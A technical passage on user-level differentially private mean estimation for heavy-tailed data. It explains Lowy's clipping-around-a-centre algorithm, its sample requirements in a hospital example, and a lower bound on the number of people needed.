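| Moment bound | Privacy term, 1 record each | Third term, 100 records each |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$ | 0.034 | 0.0034 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.011 | 0.00052 |
| $k = 4$ | 0.0063 | 0.00020 |
| $k = 8$ | 0.0027 | 0.00005 |

Asi and Liu's filter alone is not accurate enough, because it can discard the rare people whose long gradients contribute substantially to the mean. Lowy uses the filter only to find a rough centre, then clips each person's average gradient around it. Adding noise to the centre at every step would make it too inaccurate, so the algorithm keeps the centre secret and releases only a noisy average of the clipped gradients. Replacing one person moves the centre slightly, which moves each clipped gradient by at most twice as much. The proof includes this movement in the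 sensitivity.

The algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon$ people up to logarithmic factors, but the theorem's logarithmic factor is the sixth power of a quantity that is about 42 for the hospital at a failure probability of 1%. The hospital would therefore need nearly six billion patients, before counting constants. The method also computes about $(nm)^2$ gradients, which is $10^{14}$ for the hospital.

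Lowy's first result on estimating means has the same three terms, with moments measured around the mean. Earlier methods either worked only for a limited range of $n$ or needed about $d/\varepsilon$ people. The minimum of about $1/\varepsilon$ people is necessary, because Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan showed in 2022 that with at most $\ln(1/\delta)/(3\varepsilon)$ people, and $\delta \le \varepsilon^2$, no algorithm can guarantee a finite error for a mean that may lie anywhere. For the hospital's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this applies to four people or fewer.

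The second result assumes that the $k$-th moment is at most 1 in every direction. Reaching an error of $\alpha$ then takes, up to logarithms,

$$\frac dm\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2} + \frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{k/(k-1)}}\right) + \frac1\varepsilon$$

people. The best earlier algorithm needed $d/\varepsilon$ in place of $1/\varepsilon$, because each round of its refinement had to be accurate to within $1/\sqrt d$ of the clipping radius. Lowy requires each round only to improve on the last, and shrinks the radius as the estimate gets better. With 1,000 measurements, 100 records per person, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a target error of 1, this reduces the requirement from more than 1,000 people to about 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.
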